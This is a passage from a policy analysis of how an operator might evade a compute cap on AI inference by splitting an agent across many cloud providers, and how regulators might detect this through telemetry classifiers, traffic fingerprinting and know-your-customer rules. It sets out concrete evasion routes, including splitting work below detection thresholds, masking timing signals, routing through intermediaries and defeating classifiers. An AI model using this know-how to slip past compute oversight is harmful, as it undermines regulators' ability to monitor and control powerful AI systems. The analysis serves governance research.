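Several research groups have nevertheless built systems that divide models this way over the internet, mostly for people whose GPUs are too small to hold a whole model. In Petals, the best known, each volunteer hosts a few layers, and the user's computer passes the activations from one volunteer to the next. In *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models*, Sun, He and colleagues (2025) improved how Petals assigns layers and routes requests. They ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 9 virtual servers made from three A100 GPUs, then on 26 made from eight. They emulated the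 distances in software, and one set-up had a 100 ms round trip and 100 Mbps between clusters. Their version took about one to two seconds per token, compared with four to seven for the original.

Most of that improvement came from reserving more GPU memory for caches, so that new requests did not have to queue. Sending one token's activations between clusters took only about 0.12 seconds. Still, a second per token is 100 times slower than the workers in the example.

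*PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that avoids long-distance boundaries between stages by keeping all the layers of each model copy within one region. It uses as few stages as possible and picks the fastest available path for each request. Tong and colleagues tested it on seven machines in separate data centers, about 10 ms apart, running a 32-billion-parameter model. Its throughput averaged 1.58 times that of HexGen, an earlier system, and reached 3.6 times in the best case, when it completed 0.40 requests a second. The paper's figures for 256 GPUs cover only how long the scheduler takes to make decisions.

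BloomBee, an extension of Petals built by Chen and colleagues, runs models across distant sites. In a test of Petals, moving a 30-billion-parameter model from a data center to three sites in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania raised the transfer time from 10 to 58 ms per step, and communication's share of inference time from 18% to 57%. BloomBee is meant to reduce this delay. It compresses activations, moves caches into ordinary memory so that each GPU can hold more layers, and sends one group of requests while it computes another.

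BloomBee can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This saves round trips but sends more data on each one. Speculative decoding raised throughput by 12.5% on a 45 Gbit/s network but lowered it by about a fifth at 250 Mbit/s.

Most of BloomBee's tests used up to eight GPUs on emulated links. A run over real links between three GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada produced 108 tokens a second, compared with 89 for Petals. Thirty-two requests shared that output, so each got 3.4 tokens a second. Chen and colleagues recommend the system for offline jobs such as processing large sets of documents, where nobody is waiting for an answer.

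These experiments are tiny compared with an agent running on hundreds of thousands of chips, but an operator renting modern chips would rarely need to divide a model this way. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 GB at 16-bit precision, which fits in one server with eight H100s. The operator would need to divide it only if providers had to report capacity above a very low threshold. At a threshold of 10^15 FLOP/s, each provider could supply only one H100 without filing a report, and the model would not fit on it. The operator would have to spread the layers over at least three providers and accept the network delay on every token. A low threshold can therefore make evasion much slower as well as harder to arrange.

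### Partial results within layers

Chips can also split the arithmetic within a single layer, a method called tensor parallelism. They usually have to combine their results twice per layer, or 120 times per token in a 60-layer model. If each exchange takes 50 ms, the exchanges add six seconds per token. Sun and colleagues note that engineers generally consider this method impractical over long distances, and none of the three internet systems uses it between sites.

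Large models need this kind of sharing to run fast, so each useful part of a divided agent must have whole servers, or at least several chips with fast links between them. Spare GPUs scattered across servers are a poor substitute. In the cloud clusters that Lin, Peng and colleagues studied for *FlexPipe*, the chance of finding one GPU with at least 85% of its memory free was 8.7%, and the chance of finding four such GPUs in the same server was 0.02%. Those clusters were crowded and services shared their GPUs, but a customer who reserves whole servers would avoid this problem.

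### Why training is harder to divide

When several sites train one model together, each keeps a copy and works on different examples. Each site calculates gradients, which indicate how to adjust every parameter, and the sites have to combine them to keep their copies the same. With 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, each site sends about 200 GB per exchange. If the sites exchange gradients after every training step and a step takes ten seconds, each site has to send 160 Gbit/s.

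Newer training methods such as DiLoCo let sites train for longer between exchanges. Exchanging once every 500 steps would reduce average traffic to 0.32 Gbit/s, about the same as the workers' text messages in the example. Training and inference therefore differ much less in traffic than they used to.

Another advantage of inference over training is that the parameters do not change. Copies of a model at different providers stay identical without any communication, and a site that drops out does not hold up or damage the other copies. Arguments that long-distance training is too slow or fragile to worry about therefore have little bearing on divided agents.

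### Running one agent at many sites

Each site needs a copy of the model's parameters, or weights. Sending 200 GB of weights takes under three minutes at 10 Gbit/s and costs $18 at AWS's standard rate, so supplying 201 sites would cost about $3,600. Storing the copies in GPU memory adds little expense, because a large agent needs thousands of them even in one building. Leaks are a bigger concern for a developer with secret weights, since it would have to trust 201 companies to protect them.

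An operator who doesn't have a model's weights can run it only where its developer offers it, which may rule out most providers on a list of 201. The operator could use different models in different places, since they can all exchange text. But some workers would then be less capable than others, and one model generally cannot use another's KV cache.

AWS's *Tenet 4. Do not spread contiguous workloads across clouds* advises customers against dividing connected work among providers. AWS warns that data is hard to keep consistent and that each provider has its own interfaces, security arrangements and procedures. AWS has an obvious commercial interest in this advice, but the difficulties are real, especially with dozens of providers. For customers who must divide their work anyway, AWS recommends loosely connected parts that exchange messages and transfer data in bulk. A team of agents that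 communicate in text already works in a similar way.

Shared memory needs more care. If all 900,000 workers took jobs from one list and each updated it every ten minutes, the list would receive 1,500 updates a second. It could handle only about ten a second if every update had to wait for confirmation from another continent before the next could begin. The operator would have to give each site its own list and reconcile the lists now and then, so workers would sometimes act on old information or duplicate one another's work.

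A single coordinator would not keep up either. If each worker sent a 100-token report every ten minutes, the coordinator would have to read 150,000 tokens a second. Ling and colleagues take about 0.1 ms per token, or 10,000 tokens a second, as a typical reading speed, so the agent would need at least 15 coordinators just to read the reports. One or more coordinators at each site could summarise the local work and send the summaries to a main coordinator, which would also reduce traffic between providers.

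If the main coordinator failed, or its provider suspended the account, the whole agent could stall unless another site had an up-to-date copy of the coordinator's plans. Failures also become more common as the number of providers grows. If each provider is independently unavailable 0.1% of the time, an agent with three shares is missing at least one 0.3% of the time, and an agent with 201 shares 18% of the time. Most of the work can continue without one small share if no other worker is waiting for its results.

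### Losses from coordination

Large teams also waste effort when all their workers are in one building. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents coding projects with 20 subtasks each. The median team was 1.36 times as fast as one agent when the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, but only 0.88 times as fast when the agents chose their own. Agents overwrote one another's files and started subtasks before the code they depended on existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

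Fixed assignments also made teams spend longer waiting for their slowest member. On projects whose subtasks mostly had to be done in order, preassigned teams worked 1.13 times as fast as one agent, on average, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. An operator near the cap would use part of its legal computing allowance on those extra tokens instead of on useful work.

Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, giving teams and single agents the same computing budget. Teams did up to 81% better than one agent on financial analysis, which divides easily, and up to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked independently, but only 4.4-fold when a coordinator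 checked their work. The paper's statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance, so it would be a poor guide to how well a new team will do.

In *SquidAgent*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the loss to workers reconstructing context that the coordinator already has. Their system divides a task only when it expects the time saved to exceed this overhead, and was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found that efficiency does not rise in proportion to the number of agents, and that structured communication helps. Structure is unavoidable with 900,000 workers, because they could form about 400 billion different pairs.

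Experiments with a handful of agents may understate how well large teams of newer models perform. The 1,000 Claude agents that reproduced the Fermat proof finished about nine times as fast as the dozens that first wrote it. However, a proof is unusually easy to divide, because agents can prove separate lemmas and a computer can check each one.

### The limit set by serial work

Adding providers gives the operator more workers but does not speed up any one of them. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of reasoning 3.6 million tokens long takes ten hours, however many workers the operator has. Faster chips or a faster model would reduce that time, but dividing the model between distant sites would add to it.

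Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, describes the consequence. If a fraction p of a task can be spread over N workers and the rest has to be done in order, then

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

The speedup can never exceed 20 when p is 95%, or 2 when p is 50%. In experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, the law held as an upper limit, and teams often fell short of it.

At the scale of the cap, even a very small serial part of a project matters. Suppose a project has 4.5 million worker-hours that divide perfectly, plus some reasoning that one worker has to do in sequence. An operator at the cap has 450,000 workers, and one who evades it to run at twice the cap has 900,000.

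| Serial part | Time at the cap | Time at twice the cap | Speedup from evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 hours | 5 hours | 2.0 |
| 1 hour | 11 hours | 6 hours | 1.8 |
| 10 hours | 20 hours | 15 hours | 1.3 |
| 100 hours | 110 hours | 105 hours | 1.05 |

The ten-hour serial part is only about two millionths of the total work, but because of it, doubling the workforce makes the job only a third faster. The operator would also pay for twice as many chips for three quarters of the time, which raises the rental bill by half unless the operator could use them for other work during the serial part.

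*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts Amdahl's law to agents by multiplying N by an efficiency E, which is below 1 when coordination wastes some of the workers' effort. Suppose the team at the cap loses no effort to coordination and the divided team has an efficiency of 0.8. The divided team's 900,000 workers then do the work of 720,000, and the project with ten serial hours takes 16.25 hours instead of 15. At an efficiency of 0.5, the operator gains nothing by evading the cap.

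Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but an operator might prefer to do more work in the same time. With twice as many workers, an agent could test twice as many candidate drugs or search twice as much code for security flaws. But if those jobs are completely independent, Aguirre's definition treats them as separate systems, and the operator can run them all legally. Evasion is most useful for work that can be divided easily but whose results must be combined, such as a search for security flaws in which workers examine different programs for hours and then use one another's discoveries.

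## Detecting divided workloads from computing and traffic records

The messages between a divided agent's sites are too small to stand out on a network, but providers keep other records that might reveal the agent. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes what they already collect. Billing records show what hardware each customer rents and for how long, and are hard for the customer to falsify. Providers also measure power use, traffic between servers, and the volume, timing and destination of data leaving a cluster. Some log how busy each chip is. Providers normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data.

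A provider can use computing and traffic records to estimate how much computing a customer did (compute accounting) and what kind of work it was, such as training, inference or a weather simulation (workload classification). To enforce an inference cap, a regulator also needs to know which workloads belong to the same agent. Seferis and Fist give a detailed method for linking training workloads, and conclude that it is probably feasible to detect when training has been split up to evade oversight (compute structuring). They argue from scenarios and report no trial on a provider's real records.

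### Seferis and Fist's method

The method rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.
2. Providers can measure each workload's operations, memory use, internal bandwidth and outside traffic without reading its contents.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers may report large workloads and their owners to one another or to a central body, perhaps with coded identifiers in place of names.
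5. Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

Providers already take most of the measurements the method needs, but they do only some of the necessary reporting. The method can succeed by slowing secret training without making it impossible. Seferis and Fist would count it a success if secret training took three years or more, since other developers would have overtaken the evaders by then.

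The method is meant to detect *sequential* structuring (consecutive jobs), *disaggregated* structuring (copies that train at the same time and exchange updates) and *masking* (training disguised as other work).

The first of two algorithms labels each workload:

1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the workload is for. If the customer declares training, the label is "training".
2. Otherwise, the provider looks up the workload's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its servers.
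3. It compares these figures with three thresholds, called C, R and B respectively.
4. If all three figures reach their thresholds, the label is "training". If only one or two do, it is "potentially training", and if none does, "non-training".

The second algorithm examines all of one customer's workloads together:

1. For every time interval between the start of the earliest workload and the end of the latest, it gathers the workloads that might be training.
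2. It adds up the operations of workloads that run one after another. If the total reaches C, or the combined speed reaches R, it marks the customer for inspection.
3. It applies the same two tests to workloads that run at the same time, but adds them together only if they exchange more data than a fourth threshold, D.
4. It repeats the tests on combinations of consecutive and simultaneous workloads.

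In the second algorithm, C is the legal threshold, such as the 10^26 operations that triggered reporting under the 2023 US executive order. Seferis and Fist suggest a lower C of 10^24 for the first algorithm, to detect pieces of a larger run. They set R so low that training a frontier model below it would take three to four years, which is 0.8 to 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^26 operations. B corresponds to the speed of the best links between GPUs.

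D is the size of a frontier model multiplied by the expected number of updates during training, then reduced by a few orders of magnitude for safety. Seferis and Fist give no figure. For the earlier example of a 200 GB model, a million updates would total 200 million GB. Reducing that by three orders of magnitude gives a D of 200,000 GB, or 200 terabytes (TB).

Sequential structuring does little to evade R. A developer performing 10^26 operations in 100 days has to average 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about eleven times R, whether the work runs as one job or fifty. Seferis and Fist argue that masking fails because it can only add activity, and the training still needs the same operations, speed and bandwidth. They accept some false alarms, reasoning that few companies can afford frontier training and that inspecting them unnecessarily would not cost much.

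The method detects disaggregated training from the updates that copies of a model exchange. Seferis and Fist expect this traffic to remain detectable even after a thousandfold reduction, and probably to occur at regular intervals. The only case they name in which the method would fail is training whose parts exchange almost nothing.

Compression can reduce the traffic that decentralised training produces, even for large models. Some earlier decentralised runs had at most a billion parameters, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes a later one with 72 billion, which compressed its updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. The timing of the traffic may not be a reliable clue either. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised once every 38 minutes, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points out that an operator could lengthen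 the gaps to obscure the pattern.

### The method applied to a divided agent

Agents that exchange text normally send almost no data between sites. The table applies the four thresholds to an agent that runs at twice Aguirre's cap and whose workers send other sites a tenth of what they write.

| Threshold | One of 3 shares | One of 201 shares |
|---|---|---|
| C: 10^24 operations | reached after 4.2 hours | reached after 11.6 days |
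| R: 0.8 to 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 6.7 × 10^19, far above | 1.0 × 10^18, borderline |
| B: speed of the best GPU links | no need to reach it | no need to reach it |
| D: 200 TB between sites | 104 TB with each other share in 100 days | 0.015 TB with each other share in 100 days |

D is the biggest problem. The 1,000-agent team took 28.7 hours to complete the Fermat proof. In that time, all the sites of this far larger agent would exchange only 3.7 TB in total, and they would need 64 days to exchange 200 TB. The second algorithm would therefore treat the shares as unrelated and never add them together.

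Lowering D would not help much, because a company copying its backups from one cloud to another over a 10 Gbit/s line sends 3.7 TB in 50 minutes. The agent's type of traffic is also normal for an inference service, which has to receive requests and send back answers. Seferis and Fist can treat outside traffic as a warning sign in a training run because training normally doesn't require communication with the outside world.

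Bandwidth between servers is no more informative, because servers that each hold a complete copy of the model exchange little data during inference. Large training runs need much more bandwidth, so *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* presents a prototype that caps a cluster's internal bandwidth to prevent them while allowing inference. A cluster that complied with such a limit could still host part of a divided agent.

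The assumption that evaders need months also fails. In 28.7 hours, the agent performs 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the legal threshold of 10^26, while exceeding the inference cap the whole time. A regulator who reviewed the records monthly could discover the breach long after the agent had finished. The assumption of fewer than ten capable providers may hold for an agent split into three huge shares, but not for one split into 201.

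The speed test, R, still applies. R is close to Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s, so an operator trying to stay below both might need more shares. If R is 0.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the agent needs about 250 shares instead of 201.

Adding up a customer's workloads is the most useful idea to keep. For an inference cap, a regulator could ignore B and D and add the FLOP/s of everything a customer is running at a given moment. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that a customer's total use sets an upper limit on the size of any single workload. If the total is below the cap, none of the customer's agents can exceed it, but if it is above, the regulator has to find out whether the workloads are connected.

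This works no matter how the operator divides the agent or how little its parts communicate, as long as the providers recognise that they are serving the same customer and pool their figures. Adding fake work to disguise the agent would only raise the total.

The number of false alarms depends on the cap. At a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, a regulator would flag only customers using a total of about 297,000 H100s or more at 34% utilization. Few customers are that large, so the regulator could investigate each one, much as Seferis and Fist envisage. At a cap of 10^17 FLOP/s, it would flag customers using as few as about 297 H100s and would have to investigate many ordinary businesses.

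### Telling inference from training

A customer's total computing also includes training, which does not count toward Aguirre's rate, so a provider has to recognise training to subtract it. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on AI workloads from an MIT computing cluster, but warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

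In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a classifier could detect training runs that had been deliberately disguised. The classifier uses nine telemetry measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They sampled these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included 867 of training, 421 of them disguised, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining.

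The classifier combines the votes of 400 decision trees, each applying a series of yes-or-no tests to statistics from the readings. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. This is possible partly because training has to calculate how to adjust the model as well as run it, so it takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. A developer can spread out or reduce those calculations but cannot train a model without them.

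The classifier misclassified other work as training 3.06% of the time. It classifies readings in 30-second windows, so at that rate a chip running inference all day would set off about 88 false alarms. Errors probably cluster in particular workloads, so a few honest customers might trigger alarms all day even if the provider ignored isolated ones.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds alternately inventing disguises and retraining the classifier. It learned to catch every kind of disguise it had seen. Against unfamiliar disguises, it averaged 95.2% when their designers had no access to the classifier, but only 43% to 87% when they had studied how an earlier version worked. This is encouraging for a provider that can keep its classifier secret and update it often.

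The experiments used at most eight GPUs at a time and did not include inference for many simultaneous users, a workload that a provider would constantly need to recognise. The results also assume that nobody can falsify the readings. A company running its own data center controls the software that reports those readings, while a customer renting chips from a cloud provider may not.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Their four methods of disguising training reduced its speed by 28% to 69%, and a classifier trained on other disguises still caught most attempts. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, studies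 measurements for cases where a regulator can trust neither the chip nor the computer that controls it.

All these disguises were attempts to hide training. Under an inference cap that exempts training, an operator would instead have an incentive to disguise inference as training. A classifier's success at detecting hidden training does not show how well it would detect disguised inference. A regulator could avoid the problem by counting all computing toward the cap except what the customer proved was training.

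Even a perfect classifier would not reveal whose agent the inference serves. Suppose one server answers requests from 1,000 strangers, while an identical server runs 1,000 workers of one agent. Both perform the same arithmetic for each token and may draw the same power. The agent's workers might reread long shared histories or work all night, but unrelated customers' coding agents do that too. Under Aguirre's definition, the difference is whether one worker's results affect another's, and measuring the chips' power and temperature would not reveal that.

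### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

Records of what enters and leaves a data center come closer to showing such connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would fingerprint all of this data using hashes, which are short codes that change if the data changes and that nobody can convert back into the data.

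The device would sit between the data center and the outside world. It would remove details in which the data center's operator could hide messages, such as arbitrary numbers in packet headers. It would then release the packets on a fixed schedule and send only the hashes to an inspector, while the operator kept the original data. Later, the inspector could select some of the hashes, and the operator would have to supply the matching inputs and outputs to a secure facility. The facility would rerun the declared computation and check that it produced the same result.

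An inspector could check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If 0.1% of the records were false, a sample of 3,200 would include at least one false record with 96% probability. After enough successful checks, the inspector could be fairly confident that the cluster had no spare time for undeclared work.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year's outgoing data from a data center with 100,000 GPUs would take up about 1.26 billion GB and cost about €22.5 million to store. Even under their deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that is less than 1% of what such a data center costs.

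Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the complete design. It works only if inspectors can physically ensure that no other connections leave the building. The model's outputs could also still carry some hidden messages, because a rerun does not always reproduce the outputs exactly.

The scheme is meant to expose undeclared work, but an agent divided across sites may not involve any. Each site can truthfully declare that it ran a permitted model, along with the inputs it received and the outputs it produced. Every hash would match, and each site would pass its inspection. The check doesn't require the inspector to ask where the inputs came from or what the customer did with the outputs.

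The stored data would be more useful in a later investigation. An investigator with records from two sites could look for outputs of one that became inputs to the other, the evidence a causal-graph rule requires. The hashes alone would probably not reveal this, because each site may package the same text differently.

Keeping that evidence creates a large privacy risk. The inspector would normally see only hashes, but somebody would have to store everything the data center's customers sent and received, including private conversations and unpublished code. Providers now generally avoid retaining such material. A regulator could limit the storage requirement to very large customers, though those companies also have the most valuable secrets.

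### Timing, destinations and content

Without that kind of archive, an investigator would have to infer the connections from circumstantial evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a single actor may be coordinating all of a cloud provider's customers. This precaution is reasonable when planning for evasion, but a regulator who applied it to an inference cap would have to treat each large provider as one very large agent.

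The shares of a divided workload may start, stop or change speed together, which is one clue that they are linked. If a coordinator runs out of tasks, workers at every provider will soon be idle. An outage at the provider hosting the main coordinator could be even more revealing, because shares elsewhere may stall within minutes.

However, unrelated accounts would often match by coincidence. Suppose that the 323 providers SemiAnalysis tracks each submitted hourly activity records for ten large customers. These 3,230 accounts would form about 5.2 million pairs. A test that wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a thousand would produce about 5,200 false links. Real customers would probably produce more, because many businesses are active during the same working hours and react to the same events.

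An agent with three shares would add only three genuine links to that list. But each share would use about 198,000 H100s, so a regulator could compare only the few accounts of that size. An agent with 201 shares would be easier to find in the full list, because each share would match 200 others, while an unrelated account would match about three by chance.

The operator could weaken these signals. Large rental contracts run for years, so their start and end dates are weak evidence about a particular task, and giving the workers other jobs while they wait would keep the chips steadily busy. These extra jobs might cost the operator little, since it has already paid for the chips. The records are also commercially sensitive, because a competitor could use them to work out when a company was preparing a new product.

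Another clue is the same network address appearing in several providers' traffic logs, which may happen if every share reports to the same coordinator. But unrelated customers also connect to the same code libraries, storage services and AI companies, so an investigator would need to look for unusual destinations. Searching these logs can also expose a customer's suppliers and business partners. An operator could hide the shared address by passing messages through intermediaries. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* considers internet monitoring likely to be ineffective against distributed training because the traffic is encrypted, fairly small and easy to disguise. It considers tracking chips and rewarding whistleblowers more promising. Text exchanged between agents would be at least as hard to pick out as training traffic.

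The content of the work would be much stronger evidence. Two shares of a divided workload might contain the same unpublished instructions, work on different parts of one program, or quote each other's results. A company that sells access to its own model processes this text and may be able to compare it, but a company that only rents out chips usually cannot read it. Secure hardware that hides a customer's data from the provider would make comparison harder still.

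Matching content can also be misleading, because thousands of customers use the same published agent software with the same standard instructions, and many work on the same public code. An investigator would have to find something that unrelated customers were unlikely to share, such as a new result from one site appearing in another site's instructions a few seconds later.

Searching every customer's text for such matches would be mass surveillance to enforce a rule that only a handful of companies could break. In the United States, it might also face constitutional challenges, since courts may treat a provider that monitors customers for the government as the government's agent. Computing totals may have weaker legal protection than encrypted content, so a regulator could use them to choose which customers to investigate, then seek a court order for the content of only those customers'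 workloads.

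## Know-your-customer checks on those who rent AI compute

Computing totals help a regulator only if the regulator knows which customers they belong to. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to verify who a customer is and who owns or controls it, and banks have followed them for decades. A KYC rule for compute providers would link each part of a split agent to a verified name. Investigators would then know which customers to question, although the rule would not reveal that the parts work together.

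### Egan and Heim's scheme

Microsoft had suggested KYC for advanced AI before Egan and Heim worked out a detailed scheme in 2023. The provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it would also collect a date of birth, nationality, home address and official identification number, and check them against government registries. The definition of a beneficial owner comes from American financial rules and covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it.

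The customer would also describe in general terms what the computing was for. If the customer planned to rent the chips to someone else, the provider would look into that arrangement. After the sale, the provider would watch for changes, such as a large increase in chips or signs that a customer who had declared inference was training models. It would keep records of large sales it made or refused, and report customers that fitted a government's description of high risk. Warning signs could include unclear funding or a request for far more computing than the leading models need.

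These checks would begin at a threshold measured in total operations. Egan and Heim proposed starting with the amount needed to train a model like GPT-4. The provider would get a warning when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut the customer off at 100% if the checks were incomplete. They expected few customers to be close to the threshold, because most use far less computing or far more. Very large orders also usually go through a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance.

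*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) applied the scheme to export controls. Once a chip has been sold abroad, the seller's government has little control over who uses it, but a provider can keep checking who uses a rented chip. Heim and Egan supported a trigger of 10^26 operations, the figure in the 2023 US executive order. They also wanted providers to report every six months the amount of compute that customers in each region were renting below the trigger, since a sudden rise in small rentals might indicate structuring.

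### A trigger for inference

A threshold based on total operations works badly for an inference cap. If an agent running at twice Aguirre's cap is split into three shares, each share reaches 10^26 operations in about 17 days. With 201 shares, each takes more than three years. A regulator also cannot assume that few customers will be near the threshold, because an operator can choose shares that fall just below it.

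A better trigger would be the combined speed of the chips in the contract, which the provider knows before the customer starts using them. To stay below a trigger of 10^18 FLOP/s, the agent at twice the cap would need 589 contracts, the same number as under any capacity rule set at that level. At a trigger of 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s, it would need 5,883 contracts, or about 18 with each of the 323 providers that SemiAnalysis tracks.

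The lower trigger would still exempt most individuals and small businesses. Renting 100 chips for a year at $5 an hour per chip costs about $4.4 million, and it is reasonable to ask a customer spending that much to identify its owners.

### The law in December 2026

The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud providers on 29 January 2024. Under a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks, the rule would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. A second part, based on the 2023 order on AI, would have required them to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, explained that foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to run identification programs. American providers would have been responsible for those resellers' checks,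 according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

The proposal appears to have stalled. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists the department as processing the responses. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* describes it as proposed but not enacted. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025, but not the 2021 order from his first term.

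*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a set of proposals published by Vanderbilt University, suggests that Congress revive the rule. Its sample bill would give the Commerce Department 90 days to finalise the rule and would drop the reports on AI training, which critics had argued did not address proven risks and would be hard to administer. Others had questioned whether the executive orders gave the department enough authority, and an act of Congress would help to settle that question.

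The bill would do little to enforce an inference cap. It would identify foreign customers but not collect their computing totals, and an operator with an American company would largely escape the checks. Another part of the bill would slightly help agents split across providers, by banning the fees that the cloud providers it covers charge for moving data out. Those fees make it expensive to send a KV cache between providers.

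Some American customers already face checks through export controls. The US government has attached KYC conditions to particular chip exports and agreements with other countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). An export rule of November 2026 also makes some data centers' licences depend on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would allow but not require providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

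Of the other main jurisdictions, China has the broadest identity rule. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires companies to obtain users' real identities before providing network access and several other online services, and Chinese cloud companies verify their customers. The law does not address computing speed or require providers to add up a customer's use.

The EU, the UK and Singapore do not appear to have a general rule requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of people who rent AI chips. The EU's AI Act places its duties on those who develop and use AI systems, and the EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, regulates cloud providers' security. In the UK, company directors and controllers had to start verifying their identities with the company register in November 2025, which could make a provider's checks easier but does not require providers to check their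 customers. Singapore's February 2025 guidelines for cloud providers and data centers are voluntary and concern security and reliability.

### Renting chips and calling a hosted model

An operator can also run workers without renting chips, by sending requests to a model that a developer or cloud company hosts. The Commerce proposal might not have covered this, because it applied to services on which customers can run software they choose, and someone who calls a hosted model uses software the provider chose.

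Hosted models also make an agent's speed harder to measure. Requests from many customers run on the same chips, so no chips are dedicated to the agent. The provider can count the agent's tokens, but converting tokens into FLOP/s requires knowing how many active parameters the model has. Developers often keep that number secret, so a rule would have to require them to supply a conversion factor.

Different companies also know different things about the same customer:

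| Company | Who the customer is | How much computing it uses | What its requests contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider renting out chips | yes | yes | usually not |
| Developer selling access to its own model | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloud company hosting a developer's model | yes | in tokens | possibly |
| Developer of a model hosted by that cloud | often not | often only a combined total | often not |
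| Reseller | yes, if it checks | yes | often |
| Company supplying the reseller | only the reseller | only the reseller's total | possibly, but without names |

An operator could buy access to the same model from its developer, two cloud companies and a reseller. If the operator split its work evenly among them, the developer might know the customer's name for only a quarter of the work and nothing useful about the rest. A know-your-customer rule for hosted models would have to specify which company does the checking. The obvious choice is the company that bills the final customer, though that may be a small reseller in another country.

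### Subsidiaries and shell companies

Know-your-customer checks work best against an operator that rents through several subsidiaries and answers truthfully. If five subsidiaries each rent from a different provider, each subsidiary must name the people who control the parent company. The five providers then have matching records, but someone has to compare them to notice the match.

A shell company, which exists mainly on paper, can hide that connection. The 25% ownership test alone would miss the owners of a company with five equal investors, because each holds only 20%. The provider would then have to find out who exercises substantial control, which is much harder to determine from documents. Nominee directors, who hold the post on someone else's behalf, make this even harder.

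Egan and Heim hoped for help from a new American rule that, from January 2024, required companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, so a provider could not rely on that register to identify an American shell company's owners. Banks still have to ask business customers about their owners, but WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that FinCEN proposes to change how often they do so. In the EU, the Court of Justice ended unrestricted public access to ownership registers in 2022, on privacy grounds.

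Egan and Heim also suggested that government investigators make spot checks, which would be practical if only a few companies rent that much computing. An investigator could visit a company's offices, ask what it does and trace its money. A company with no staff or products would have trouble explaining why it rents 198,000 H100s. Renting three would attract less suspicion, so spot checks become less useful as the cap falls.

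Even perfect ownership records would miss a joint venture. Two unrelated companies could run one agent together and each pass every check, because KYC identifies a customer's owners but not its partners. A provider could ask customers to declare such partners. An operator already evading the cap would probably lie, but prosecutors could then try to prove that the declaration was false.

### Fraudulent accounts and resold access

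The best-documented case of large-scale account splitting involves hosted models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities of its Claude models. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and Anthropic said the companies used these to train their own models, a technique called distillation. One reseller network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

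Anthropic linked the accounts through network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronised activity. Other companies that had seen some of the same behaviour helped confirm the link. The evidence linking the accounts therefore came mostly from how they were used, and much less from documents customers had supplied.

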